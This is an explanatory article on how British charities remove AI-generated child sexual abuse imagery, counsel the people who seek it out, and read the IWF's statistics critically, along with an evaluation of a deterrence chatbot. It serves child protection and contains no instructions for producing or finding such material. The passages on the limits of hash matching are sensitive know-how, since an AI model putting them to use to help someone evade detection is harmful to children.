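# The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, the Internet Watch Foundation and AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery

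## Who removes the images and who works with offenders

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is any image or video that shows the sexual abuse of a person under 18. Since 2023, people have also made it with generative AI, either by generating a new image or by altering an ordinary photograph of a real child. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds these images online and works to remove them. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, also a British charity, works with people who view or make them, or who fear they will. A third charity, the National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children (NSPCC), supports affected children, chiefly through Childline, its counselling service for under-18s.

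The online industry set up the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in 1996 as a self-regulatory body, and industry still provides most of its money. Its *Trustees’ Annual Report & Accounts* (2025) shows 210 member companies and an income of £7.05 million for the year to March 2025, including £795,000 from Nominet, which runs the .uk domain registry, and £526,000 from the Home Office. Members often run the services that the IWF wants kept free of abuse imagery, and three of its 11 trustees come from industry. The IWF cannot arrest or prosecute anyone. Its official standing comes from the Crown Prosecution Service's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the National Police Chiefs' Council, which recognises it as the "notice and take down" body for England and Wales and has it judge suspect material on behalf of the police.

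The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, founded in 1992, relies far more on state funding. The Charity Commission's *Financial history THE LUCY FAITHFULL FOUNDATION* lists its income for the same year as £5.17 million, of which £2.81 million (54%) came from government grants and contracts. The foundation has no powers over the people it helps. Most come by choice, though it also assesses people for local authorities, and in 2024/25 it worked with 373 men whom police had arrested for online sexual offences.

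The NSPCC gets most of its money from public donations. Unusually for a charity, it has a statutory power, under the Children Act 1989, to ask a court to place a child in care. That power does not cover images on a server, so the NSPCC acts on AI imagery through Childline and campaigning.

### What the law covers

British law classifies abuse images by what they look like, whether they were made with a camera or an AI model. The Protection of Children Act 1978 forbids taking or making an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child, and section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988 forbids possessing one. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Our MOU, the law and assessing content* explains that a pseudo-photograph is something that appears to be a photograph and appears to show a child, even if no such child exists. An AI image that could pass for a photograph therefore falls under these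 two Acts. Drawings, cartoons and obviously computer-made pictures fall under section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, a separate offence covering "prohibited images". (These are the statutes for England and Wales; Scotland has its own.) Photographs and realistic AI images are also graded A, B or C by severity, with A the most severe.

"Making" an image has a much broader meaning in law than in ordinary speech. The Court of Appeal held in R v Bowden that downloading an image makes a copy of it, and in R v Jayson (2002) that deliberately displaying one on a screen is enough. Someone who looks at a realistic AI image online may therefore have committed the offence even if they save nothing, though opening an email attachment with no idea what it contains is not an offence of making.

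AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery is illegal in the UK, but 40% of respondents in a Lucy Faithfull Foundation survey either thought it was legal or were unsure, according to the CSA Centre's *Artificially generated child sexual abuse images* (2024). The charities also campaigned for the separate measures that target the AI tools themselves.

"Making" is defined so broadly that it would also cover IWF analysts, who copy illegal images as part of their work. Section 46 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 gives them a defence if the copying was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and the memorandum sets out when prosecutors will accept it. Private volunteers are not covered, and anyone who looks for this material without a legitimate duty to do so is liable to prosecution. A small number of recognised bodies therefore do the removal work.

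### How an image comes down

If a realistic AI image appears on a web forum, a member of the public may report the page to the IWF's hotline, anonymously if they like, or an IWF analyst may find it while searching.

The second route opened only in 2014. Before then the IWF worked from public reports alone. The then Culture Secretary, Maria Miller, announced in *Tackling illegal images* that the government would ask it to search actively, with £1 million of extra funding from the largest internet providers, and The Register (2015) reported that prosecutors and police revised their memorandum to allow this. The Internet Watch Foundation (2014) reported that its own searches found 19,182 of the 27,850 pages it confirmed as criminal between January and November 2014, although the searches had begun only in April. Ten years later, 63% of the reports it assessed came from its own analysts, so its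 totals depend partly on how much they search and where.

An analyst then views the page and decides whether it breaks UK law. If it does, the report is classed as "actioned". In the IWF's statistics, one report usually means one web address, which can hold a single image or thousands. In 2025 analysts assessed 451,210 reports and confirmed 311,610 of them, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Executive Summary IWF Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* (2026).

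Next the analyst works out where the server is, using at least three tracing methods. The Internet Watch Foundation's *How we assess & remove content* sets out what follows:

- If the server is in the UK, the IWF checks with the police in case there is an investigation under way, then sends the hosting company a takedown notice, with which it must comply. The page often disappears within hours.
- If the server is in a country that belongs to INHOPE, an international network of similar hotlines, the report goes to the hotline there. For American servers the IWF can alert the hosting company at the same time.
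- If the country has no such hotline, the report goes to Britain's National Crime Agency, then to INTERPOL, then to the local police.

The takedown notice is the firmest of these tools, but the one the IWF can use least often. In 2024 only 987 of 291,273 actioned reports, about one in 300, concerned material on UK servers. For material hosted elsewhere, the charity sends a notification, waits for an agreed grace period, and then writes to the host directly. How long that takes depends on local procedures and how busy the local hotline is.

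Non-photographic images are even harder to remove. Many countries permit them, so the IWF cannot seek their removal abroad and can only offer companies a separate list of addresses to block.

While removal is pending, the IWF puts the page on its URL List, which members use to block access. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Our Dynamic Lists* reports that 260,699 addresses appeared on the list during 2025, but that it held only 6,923 on an average day. Staff check the list daily and update it twice a day, dropping pages that no longer carry the material. Blocking is a stopgap because the image remains on the server, where anyone whose provider does not use the list can still reach it.

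Software calculates a hash, or digital fingerprint, from the image file. Members compare new uploads with the IWF's Hash List, which has 3,224,085 entries, and block any match before it appears, so nobody has to look at the image again. This works well for photographs because offenders share the same images for years, and one assessment can block many later copies.

AI makes hashing less effective because a hash matches only an image that somebody has already found and assessed. A newly generated image has no hash, so a platform that checks it against all 3.2 million entries will find no match. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* mentions creators who generate large sets of images of the same child, and each image needs its own assessment before the list can stop it. Hashing does still catch AI images that recirculate after an analyst has assessed them.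 AI images were also only about 1% of the abuse images the IWF recorded in 2025, so hashing still suits most of its caseload.

One partial remedy is a classifier, software that learns from images analysts have already assessed and flags new images that resemble them. The memorandum lets the IWF keep images for up to two years for purposes that include training classifiers. A classifier's flag is a prediction and can be wrong about a lawful picture, so a person still needs to look. Neither tool addresses a further problem for the police. The CSA Centre points out that the more realistic AI images become, the harder it is for officers to know whether an image involves a real child who needs to be found.

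### How a person gets help

The Lucy Faithfull Foundation focuses on the person searching for abuse images. On some services, anyone who searches for them sees a deterrence message saying that the search is illegal and that help is available. The charity placed its first such warnings on Google and Bing in 2013. It based the later wording on research with arrested offenders. *Chatbots and warning messages* (Smith, 2024) summarises that research in four points: viewing the images is a crime, it harms children, it has consequences for the viewer and his family, and anonymous help is available.

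If he follows the link, he reaches Stop It Now, which the charity has run since 2002. He can work through self-help modules on the website without speaking to anybody, or he can call, email or use live chat. Oak (2026), in *Suffolk charity calls for earlier education as online child safety concerns rise*, reported that 330,610 people sought advice from Stop It Now in 2025 over online sexual behaviour involving children. The helpline dealt with 8,435 people in the year to March 2025, so most of the 330,610 must have used only the online material.

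On the phone, an advisor first establishes what has happened and whether any child is in immediate danger. This may lead to a safety plan for the family or an end to unsupervised contact with children. The advisor then explains what the caller can expect from the police or children's services, and presses the caller to commit to a specific step, such as putting controls on their internet use, seeing a doctor or starting the self-help modules. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *Annual report and financial statements 2024/25* (2025) describes people who call after an arrest as often suicidal, and the advisor addresses that risk first. Some callers go on to further sessions, or to longer programmes for people who have offended online.

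Of the callers, 52% are adults worried about their own thoughts or behaviour, and another 26% are worried about another adult. By the charity's count, only 18% of the callers worried about themselves were seeking help before they had harmed a child. This suggests that most of the rest called after an offence, when prevention means stopping another one. Capacity is also limited. In 2024/25, 5,135 callers failed to get through at the first attempt, and 45% of them never did.

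Callers can remain anonymous by withholding their name and other identifying details. Advisors explain at the start of the call that confidentiality is limited for callers who identify themselves. Stop It Now's *Signposting to our helpline* states that the service will pass information on if a caller who has identified himself discloses a crime or a risk of harm to anyone. Smith describes the same rule for information the police could act on.

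A man can call the helpline, describe a serious offence and hang up without giving his name. The police learn nothing, and nobody visits even if there is a child in the house. To a critic, this looks like a charity shielding offenders, largely with public money. The charity argues in Stop It Now's *Need help to stop?* that anonymity lets callers be honest, and that advisors can only make children safer if they know what is really going on.

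I think is not needed to accept the whole of that answer to see its force.

The strongest argument for anonymity is that a man who had to give his name first would probably not ring, so the police would be no better informed. Smith cites a National Crime Agency estimate that up to 830,000 adults in the UK pose some degree of sexual risk to children, far more than the police could arrest. Police Scotland evidently accepts this trade-off, since in July 2024 it launched a joint campaign that directed people to Stop It Now. However, it is hard to test the assumption that few of these callers would have come forward under their own names.

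### Where the charities meet

The two organisations' work overlaps when someone requests an address on the URL List. The person's internet provider can show a bare error message or a warning. The Internet Watch Foundation's *URL List Policy and Blocking Good Practice* supplies text for the warning, which the IWF wrote with the Lucy Faithfull Foundation. It includes the reason access failed, a statement that deliberate attempts may be criminal and that people who are arrested risk losing their families and jobs, and the number for Stop It Now. The IWF "strongly recommends" this page to members but does not require it, so whether a blocked visitor sees the helpline number depends on the provider.

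Report Remove, run by the IWF and the NSPCC, lets anyone under 18 in the UK report a nude or sexual image of themselves that has spread online or might. Childline's counsellors support the child while IWF analysts assess the image. If it is criminal, the IWF works to remove it and can have it blocked before anyone posts it. For a faked image of a real child, this partly overcomes the weakness of hashing, because the victim can submit the image before an analyst would have found it.

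Since 2025, the form has let children indicate that they believe an image is fake. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) gives 397 such reports for all of 2025 and 420 for the first six months of 2026. Analysts confirmed 221 and 268 of them respectively as criminal. The monthly rate of reports has roughly doubled, but these are not counts of AI images. "Faked" covers any digital manipulation and is the child's own account. Analysts confirm that the image is illegal, not whether it is fake. Some of the rise may also come from more children noticing the option, which is new.

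The three charities work together mostly on particular projects. Report Remove is a continuing joint service. The IWF and the Lucy Faithfull Foundation also built a chatbot for a trial on a pornography site. The IWF programmed it, and the Lucy Faithfull Foundation wrote its messages. The charities also share publicity, and an IWF press release on AI imagery included statements from the other two. In February 2025 the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, the NSPCC and three other organisations wrote jointly to the home secretary and the technology secretary about the Online Safety Act; the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's list of signatories does not include the IWF. The three charities appear to have no published standing agreement on AI imagery.

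## What the IWF has found since 2023

The IWF received its first reports of AI-generated imagery in 2023, mostly from members of the public. By October its analysts had noticed AI content in about 100 reports, but only 15 contained criminal AI-generated imagery, compared with the 255,000 webpages of abuse imagery they had confirmed the year before. The IWF's own searches suggested that much more was circulating out of public view, so analysts counted what users posted on one forum over a month. The IWF published the results in *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), shortly before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

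### One forum in one month

The forum was on the dark web, which people reach through software that hides their identity and location. Analysts identified all 20,254 AI-generated images that users posted there in September 2023. They set aside 9,146 that showed no children or were clearly legal, which left the 11,108 that looked most likely to be criminal. Twelve analysts spent a combined 87.5 hours assessing these, or about 28 seconds per image.

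IWF analysts confirmed 2,978 images as criminal: 2,562 were realistic enough for the law to treat as photographs, and 416 were prohibited non-photographic images. They graded only the realistic images by severity, placing 564 in Category A, 559 in B and 1,439 in C. Category A made up 22% of the graded images, close to the 20% that the IWF had recorded for abuse imagery across the internet in 2022. The IWF found little difference in severity between the AI imagery on this forum and other material, although some analyses had suggested that AI imagery tended to be more severe.

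These figures do not measure how common AI-generated CSAM is. The 2,978 criminal images made up 27% of those assessed, but analysts had selected images to assess because they looked criminal. The criminal images made up 15% of all the AI images posted. Neither percentage shows how much of the forum's abuse imagery was AI-generated, because the study did not count the photographs there. The IWF noted only that AI material was a small part of such forums.

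The sample was also narrow. A few regular posters supplied large batches of the images, so the monthly total could change a lot if one of them left. The forum's users generally preferred less severe imagery, so the split between categories may not hold elsewhere. The IWF acknowledged both limits. The study does establish that by September 2023, AI tools were already good enough for a small group of people to fill a forum with realistic criminal images.

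### Later counts

The forum study counted individual images, while the IWF's ordinary statistics mostly count reports, or webpages, regardless of how many images each contains. An image counts as one file even if it combines several pictures in a grid, as 180 of the AI images the IWF found from 2025 did, and a video counts as one file regardless of length. None of these counts shows the number of children, since the same child can appear in a large set of images. The forum study's images are not included in the report totals, so the IWF could find 2,978 criminal images on one forum in 2023 and still record only 51 actioned reports of AI imagery for the whole year.

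In March and April 2024, analysts returned to the same forum for another month. The IWF published the comparison that July as *What has changed in the AI CSAM landscape?* (2024). Analysts confirmed 3,512 criminal images, 18% more than in the first study, and judged 90% of the images they assessed to be realistic enough to fall under the same law as photographs. Category A accounted for 32% of the realistic criminal images, up from 22%. Analysts also found nine deepfake videos, meaning real footage altered with AI. The first study had found none, according to the IWF's *AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse a ‘stark vision of the future’*.

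This is the closest to a like-for-like comparison in the IWF's work on AI, because both studies covered the same forum for the same length of time. But the forum had so few regular posters that a change in what two or three of them made could account for much of the difference.

Outside the forum, AI content grew slowly at first. In 2023 analysts identified AI content of any kind, legal or not, in 220 of 392,660 reports, or 0.06%. The IWF described the rise up to March 2024 as "gradual and not exponential". The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* records 245 actioned reports for 2024, up from 51 in 2023, an increase of 380%. The percentage is large partly because 51 is a small base. The increase was 194 reports, in a year when the IWF actioned 291,273.

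*Full feature-length AI films of child sexual abuse will be ‘inevitable’* (IWF, 2025) reports that analysts found AI-generated CSAM on 210 webpages in the first half of 2025, up 400% from 42 in the first half of 2024. Most of this growth happened in late 2024, so it largely overlaps with the 380% rise. If 42 of the 245 reports from 2024 came in the first half of the year, 203 came in the second, nearly as many as in the first half of 2025. (If the half-year figures cover only realistic imagery, the second half of 2024 had 151 reports, and the increase from then to the first half of 2025 was 39%.)

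Analysts found 1,286 AI-generated videos in the first half of 2025, up from two in the same period a year earlier. All were realistic enough to count legally as genuine footage, and 1,006 of them (78%) were in Category A.

The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits*, published in March 2026, reports that analysts confirmed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 in 2024. Category A, the most severe category, accounted for 65% of the AI videos and 43% of the other criminal videos that the IWF saw that year. Subtracting the half-year figures leaves 2,157 AI videos for the second half of 2025. That is more than in the first half, but a smaller share of them, about 57%, were in Category A.

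The most recent figures, from autumn 2026, cover only still images. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that analysts assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as criminal in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 they found in all of 2025.

### What a 14% rise can hide

*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), which the IWF published when it released *Harm without limits*, describes the 8,029 images and videos as a 14% increase on the previous year. That implies about 7,040 items in 2024. Only 13 of those were videos, so nearly all were still images. In 2025 there were 3,443 videos and 4,586 stills. The number of still images therefore fell by about a third, while the number of videos rose about 265-fold.

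The 2024 annual report supports this. It lists 7,644 AI-generated items, of which 7,063 were realistic and 581 were prohibited non-photographic images. An increase from 7,063 to 8,029 is 13.7%, which rounds to the published 14%. The IWF's later two-year total of 15,036 implies 7,007 for 2024, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

| Realistic AI-generated material | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
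|---|---|---|---|
| Actioned reports | 193 | 491 | up 154% |
| Images and videos combined | 7,063 | 8,029 | up 14% |
| Still images | about 7,050 | 4,586 | down 35% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | about 265-fold |
| Average items per report | about 37 | about 16 | down by more than half |

These figures all cover the same two years. Reports grew much faster than items because the average report contained fewer items. People can play down the problem by citing the figures for still images instead of those for videos, which suggest that it is growing very rapidly.

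The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* suggests that people who had been making still images may have switched to video, because video tools became much more widely available in 2025. The charity does not record such switches, so this is its analysts' impression. The 2026 figures complicate the explanation, because analysts found 6,310 stills in six months, almost as many as in the whole of 2024. Either people were making a lot of stills again or analysts had become better at finding them. The six-month total is about 2.8 times the half-yearly rate for 2025 but only 1.8 times the rate for 2024, so comparing it with 2025 alone makes the increase look steeper than it would over a longer period.

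The October 2026 comparison behind the 40% figure uses 4,512 AI-generated still images for 2025, 74 fewer than the 4,586 in the IWF's annual data. Subtracting the videos from the total of 8,029 also gives 4,586. Leaving out the 180 grids doesn't explain the difference, because that would give 4,406, and the 81 prohibited images were never part of the 4,586. The IWF does not appear to have explained the difference. It may have reassessed some images, since it does revise its totals. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) put the number of videos for 2025 at 3,440, three below the later count. Using 4,586 would change the increase only slightly, from 40% to 38%.

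The overall share of realistic AI-generated CSAM in Category A hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, although *Harm without limits* describes AI-generated CSAM as "increasingly extreme". The videos are clearly more severe than the stills, but the stills became milder, which offset the effect of the videos. In the annual data, 23% of the AI stills from 2025 were in Category A, compared with 33% of those from 2024 and 2025 together, which implies about 40% for 2024. With videos included, Category A made up about 41% of all realistic AI items in 2025.

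AI imagery seems more severe than the other material the IWF finds. Among stills from 2025, 23% of AI images were in Category A, compared with 15% of the rest. The gap is wider for videos, at 65% against 43%. (The IWF's annual data give 46% rather than 43%, apparently because they average two years.) The IWF concludes that offenders are using AI to create more violent content. That may well be right, but analysts may also find AI videos in different places from other videos, and users of those places may have different preferences.

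### How far to trust the counts

The largest difficulty is that a total can rise simply because analysts searched harder or somewhere new. In 2023 the IWF said its analysts concentrated on places known to hold large amounts of photographic abuse imagery. It said it might later pay more attention to AI material "in an effort to increase the statistics", which would mean spending less time on those places. The IWF's 2025 data also list where analysts look as one influence on the number of videos.

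Reports from the public are less exposed to this problem, and in July 2024 the IWF called them "likely a better metric" of how much AI content is online. In 2023, 201 of 123,667 public reports (0.16%) included AI content. Of the 74 confirmed AI reports that the IWF actioned between April and September 2024, 58 came from the public and 16 from its own searches, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Public exposure to ‘chilling’ AI child sexual abuse images and videos increases* (2024). The headline totals for 2025 do not separate public reports from the IWF's own searches, so they cannot show how much of the later growth came from extra searching. Public reports may also rise simply because more people have heard about AI imagery.

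The published figures also depend on whether analysts can recognise AI imagery. In 2024 they recorded an image as AI-generated only if its source or metadata suggested it, so they would have counted a convincing fake without either clue as an ordinary photograph. By 2026 the IWF was reporting that its experts could identify some AI images only because they knew the victim and knew that the scene had never happened. The true number is therefore probably higher than the published one, by an unknown amount that may change from year to year.

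The IWF also uses its figures to campaign. It released the March 2026 data alongside a poll on AI regulation, and it issued the July 2025 data in two versions on the same day. In one it called for British regulation of AI, and in the other, *IWF urges for ‘loophole’ to be closed in proposed EU laws* (2025), it called for a change to European legislation. The measure in the headlines has varied: reports for 2024, webpages in July 2025, videos in January 2026, images and videos combined in March and stills in October. Someone who read only the headlines would see a continuous rise and miss the fall in still images during 2025. Changing the measure does not make the figures false, and the IWF publishes enough of the other totals for outsiders to check them. But it is a reason to look for the measure a press release leaves out.

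The IWF has sometimes described the growth in stronger terms than its data support. In the foreword to *Harm without limits*, its chief executive, Kerry Smith, writes that the volume and severity of AI imagery have increased "exponentially" since October 2023. The executive summary says volumes continue to "rise steadily", which fits an increase from 7,063 to 8,029 much better.

The counts are a minimum. Analysts viewed and confirmed at least 8,029 realistic items in 2025. Searching alone does not easily explain the growth in video, because analysts were already looking at AI material in 2024 and found only 13 videos, and AI tools improved greatly between the two years. The 265-fold multiplier is much less informative because it depends heavily on that small 2024 count. If analysts had found 130 videos in 2024, the same total for 2025 would have been a 26-fold rise.

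AI imagery remains a small share of the IWF's work. The 491 AI reports from 2025 were about one in 630 of all the reports it actioned. The share was also low in 2023 at the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports, although it collects them differently. Generative AI featured in 4,700 of the more than 36 million reports it received that year.

The IWF accepts that the share is small but argues that it is a poor measure of the risk. People can generate any number of images undetected on their own computers, so analysts may find only a fraction of what exists. Material has also spread beyond the dark web, and 73 of the 74 reports from mid-2024 concerned the publicly accessible internet. The IWF argues that the harm to a real child whose likeness appears in an image does not depend on how many other images exist.

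The growth in AI-generated video is the IWF's best evidence for taking small numbers seriously. In July 2024 it had nine deepfake videos from one forum and a few crude, fully synthetic clips, and it warned that they were a sign of what was coming. A year later, its analysts had confirmed more than a thousand realistic videos in six months.

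## Warnings, the chatbot trial and the helpline

Taking an image down does nothing about the person who was looking for it. In 2015, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation followed its search-engine warnings with a wider campaign to reach such people. The Home Office funded this pilot, which used adverts, short films and press coverage. According to Smith, independent evaluators found that calls to Stop It Now rose by 25% and visits to its website rose fivefold. Some users of the online self-help said they had stopped watching pornography or had put filters on their devices. The campaign brought people to the service, but the evidence that it changed their behaviour is self-reported.

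Researchers had better data for studying the reThink chatbot, the charities' main joint product, because a pornography company shared records of its visitors' searches.

### How the chatbot worked

Pornhub bans more than 28,000 search terms, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink Chatbot evaluation*. Anyone who enters one sees a warning page. From February 2021, the warning on the UK site directed people to Stop It Now. In March 2022, the chatbot appeared beside the warning, looking much like the customer service window on a shopping site.

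Users could press buttons or type messages to the chatbot, which the IWF ran. It selected replies that the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's clinicians had written in advance, and directed users towards Stop It Now. Because the chatbot did not use generative AI, it could not generate harmful replies of its own, but it also responded poorly to unexpected messages.

Researchers led from the University of Tasmania evaluated the trial. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) found that about 80% of users used only the chatbot's buttons. The researchers could read only 132 of roughly 1,650 conversations, and about half of the typed exchanges they examined had gone wrong in some way. The chatbot was busiest at 10pm, after the helpline had closed.

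### Did people search less?

The evaluation's main comparison covers July in three successive years. In July 2021, with only the warning in place, 0.101% of searches on Pornhub's UK site triggered it. In July 2022, with the chatbot running as well, the rate was 0.080%. In July 2023 the partners switched the chatbot off for four weeks, and the rate was 0.088%. The rate therefore fell by about a fifth after the chatbot launched and rose by about 9% when it was switched off. Both changes were statistically significant.

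The fall is weak evidence on its own, because banned searches declined over the two years as a whole, and Scanlan and colleagues accept that several things may have contributed. The rise in July 2023 is more interesting because it went against the trend. However, the partners had rewritten the warning twice that spring and summer, so visitors in July 2023 saw different wording from visitors in July 2021. The chatbot came back in August 2023. If it lowered the rate, the rate that month should have been lower than in the original warning-only period, but the two were not significantly different. The researchers caution that the last two periods were short.

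The trial also cannot show what the warning achieved by itself. The company's data begin in July 2021, about five months after the warning went up, so they include no baseline and would miss any immediate drop.

An earlier experiment by the Tasmanian team did have a control group. As Smith describes it, the researchers set up a fitness website and placed adverts on it for a fictitious pornography site that emphasised its performers' youth. People who clicked saw one of seven warnings or, in the control group, no warning. Far fewer of those who saw a warning went on to the site. This is stronger evidence that warnings deter people, but the site purported to offer legal pornography, and people set on finding CSAM may be harder to deter.

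### From the warning to the helpline

The chatbot was also meant to bring people to Stop It Now. Very few of them came.

| Step | Number | Chatbot displays for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot displayed | about 2.8 million | |
| Requests for information about Stop It Now | 1,656 | about 1,700 |
| Visits to the Stop It Now website | 490 | about 5,700 |
| Contacts with the helpline | 68 | about 41,000 |

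The 68 contacts came from 46 people, or one person for every 61,000 displays. The partners' records differ on the number of displays, which was between 2.2 and 2.8 million, but the proportion would not be much higher with the lower figure.

The figure of 68 is approximate. Advisors counted callers who mentioned a chatbot or a warning, and some of these had apparently seen it on another site. Other callers may have come because of the chatbot and not mentioned it. Not everyone who rang wanted to change. Some were terrified of arrest, some wanted technical help removing the warning, and a few rang to waste the advisors' time.

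The chatbot brought about 20% of new visitors to the Stop It Now landing page for Aylo, Pornhub's owner, and static warnings on Aylo's sites brought the rest. Over the trial, requests for information through the chatbot fell faster than the number of times it appeared. Scanlan and colleagues suggest that the same people kept seeing the chatbot and stopped paying attention.

*Trigger for change* (Smith, Frost and Fisher, 2026), the charity's report on its warnings programme, cites a 2014 evaluation by NatCen Social Research, which found that the helpline's advice could prompt people to change their behaviour. That evaluation predates AI-generated imagery by years, and a new independent one was due later in 2026.

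### One warning in 82% of sessions

The charity responds to the low referral numbers by arguing that most people deterred by a warning stop without clicking on anything. Its main evidence is that a single warning was enough in 82% of the sessions that triggered one. Smith calls this "a powerful finding", and Smith and colleagues wrote in 2026 that users in these sessions needed only one warning to stop offending "in that moment".

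Between May 2022 and April 2023, 2,178,513 sessions triggered at least one warning, and 1,784,093 of them (82%) triggered exactly one. That figure is sound, but it counts sessions with one banned search, not people whom the warning stopped. A session might contain only one such search for several other reasons.

Many would have ended there even without the warning. Some people mistype, or use an ambiguous term without looking for anything illegal. One helpline caller had triggered the warning while searching for pornography involving adults. Others may give up once they see that the site has blocked their search, and a blank page might have had the same effect. Without a comparison group who made the same searches and saw no warning, nobody can say how much of the 82% is due to the warning.

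The data also count sessions rather than people. Pornhub tracks sessions with a cookie, a small file stored in the browser, so one session can last for weeks or end as soon as somebody closes a private window. If a man opens a private window every night for a month, makes one banned search each time, and closes the window after seeing the warning, the data will show 30 sessions, all counted as successes.

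A user who saw the warning may also have gone to another site. Smith points out that many users stayed on Pornhub after the warning and watched other videos. This is some evidence that they didn't switch sites immediately, but it doesn't show what they did later. The researchers had no data from other sites and list this among the study's limitations.

Scanlan and colleagues looked for signs of an effect within sessions. In sessions with only one warning, it tended to come early, which they take as a possible sign that people then stopped. But it could also come early because people who visit a site for this material probably search for it first. In 37% of sessions with a warning, the banned search was the first thing the visitor did. Sessions with several warnings provide better evidence. In those with up to seven, banned searches made up a slightly smaller share of searches at the end of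 the session than at the start.

The remaining 18% of sessions, about 394,000, deserve more attention than they usually get, because users searched for banned terms at least once more after the first warning. When the charity describes a "tiny proportion" of users who persisted, it means only the roughly 0.15% of sessions with more than seven warnings.

Warnings probably stop some people, given the experiment with a control group and the pattern within sessions. The 82% is best treated as an upper limit on the share of sessions in which a single warning ended the banned searches, and the true figure could be far lower.

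### Project Intercept

The Lucy Faithfull Foundation took over the chatbot in 2024 and made it part of Project Intercept, a Nominet-funded programme that aims to put warnings on as many kinds of online service as possible. The chatbot still runs on Pornhub in the UK, and a Dutch version has run on the Belgian site since 2025. The charity is also working with two Swedish universities on a version that uses generative AI.

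Smith and colleagues report that by the end of 2025 the project had approached 50 companies and had 22 active warnings. They estimate from partners' data that users triggered the warnings at least 70 million times in 2024 and 2025, and that 682,730 people clicked through to Stop It Now. That is about one click for every 100 warnings, a much higher rate than the chatbot's.

The two rates are not really comparable. The chatbot's figure leaves out clicks on the warning beside it, and much of Project Intercept's data comes from the file storage company Mega, where a very different action triggers the warning. Mega encrypts its users' files and cannot see them, so it relies on people reporting links to CSAM. It disables the account behind a reported link, and anyone who later tries to open the link sees the warning. Someone who follows such a link has usually gone further than someone who types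 an ambiguous word into a search box, and may have more reason to want help.

The larger totals have the same weakness as the trial. The 70 million figure is a count of warnings, and one person can trigger hundreds. The charity calls them 70 million intercepted "attempts to cause harm", which assumes that every trigger was accurate, though its own report warns that rules drawn too broadly will catch harmless behaviour. Nominet's *More than 70 million attempts to access child sexual abuse imagery intercepted* describes the people who clicked as having sought support to change, which is surely true of some. The charity also reports an "engagement rate" of 81%, but this includes any visit that lasts more than ten seconds and involves a simple action such as scrolling.

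The project has produced better evidence about how to design a warning. During the pandemic, Google accidentally dropped the Stop It Now link from its UK warning, and visits from the warning fell from about 200 a week to none until Google restored the link. Bing moved its warning from the bottom of the results page to the top and made the offer of help more explicit, after which the UK click-through rate rose by 47%. The click-through rate for Mega's warning has declined since it launched in May 2024, as the chatbot's did, so companies probably need to keep changing the wording.

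Clicks don't show that people offend less. The most relevant evidence on whether they do comes from Google, which redesigned its warnings in February 2025. A Google product manager says in the Nominet release that people have since been less likely to follow one search for CSAM with another, but he gives no figures.

Nominet says that AI companies including OpenAI, Stability AI and Civitai have also deployed the warnings, and that warnings are active in "AI chatbot spaces". Neither Nominet nor the charity reports how many warnings any AI service has shown, or what users did after seeing them. The charity plans to test different wordings with an AI company before the project ends in June 2027. Warnings on a company's service will not reach people who generate images on their own computers.

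### Callers who use AI images

The charity began focusing its deterrence advertising on AI-generated imagery in November 2023, before any of these results came in, and continued until April 2024. Smith says independent evaluators assess each phase of the campaign, but gives no results for this one.

A survey published during the campaign suggests why the charity thought it was needed. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *A call to end AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2024), which the IWF supported, reports that 70% of UK adults did not know that people were already using AI to make sexual images of children. In the same survey, 40% did not know that such images are illegal, but 88% said they should be. These answers suggest that people are more often unaware of the law than opposed to it, and a warning can inform them. The charity gives neither the sample size nor the name of a polling company,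 so the percentages are only a rough guide. They also describe the general public, and people who look for these images may know the law better.

By July 2025 AI had become a more common subject on the helpline. Frances Frost, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's director of communications, said in a statement published by the Internet Watch Foundation that twice as many people had contacted Stop It Now about their own use of AI images as in the previous year. Of those who said they viewed AI images, 91% said they had also viewed sexual images of children made without AI.

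Frost gave no absolute numbers, so the doubling could be from 20 people to 40 or from 500 to 1,000. It looks faster than the overall growth in demand for Stop It Now. The Independent's *Record number of paedophiles arrested every month, police say* (2026) reports that the service had about 20% more users in 2025 than in 2024, though most used only the website. The charity's figures from March 2026 do not separate out AI.

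The Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* reports that the charity saw the number of people "using AI to view and make abuse images" double. The charity can only count the people who contact it, so the rise in callers may differ from the rise in offenders. More people were probably using AI in this way, since the IWF was finding much more such material, but publicity about AI may also have prompted more of them to call or to mention it.

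### Are AI images a substitute?

The 91% figure is relevant to the argument that some AI images are victimless because they show no real child, so nobody abused a child to make them. A stronger version is that such images could protect children. People who would otherwise look at photographs of abuse might look at synthetic images instead, reducing demand for the photographs and perhaps for the abuse behind them. If that were true, a ban on synthetic images might push some viewers back to photographs.

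Much AI-generated imagery shows real children, so this argument doesn't apply to it. Offenders alter ordinary pictures of children they know, or make new images of children whose abuse is already on record. Those children are victims whatever effect the images have on the viewer.

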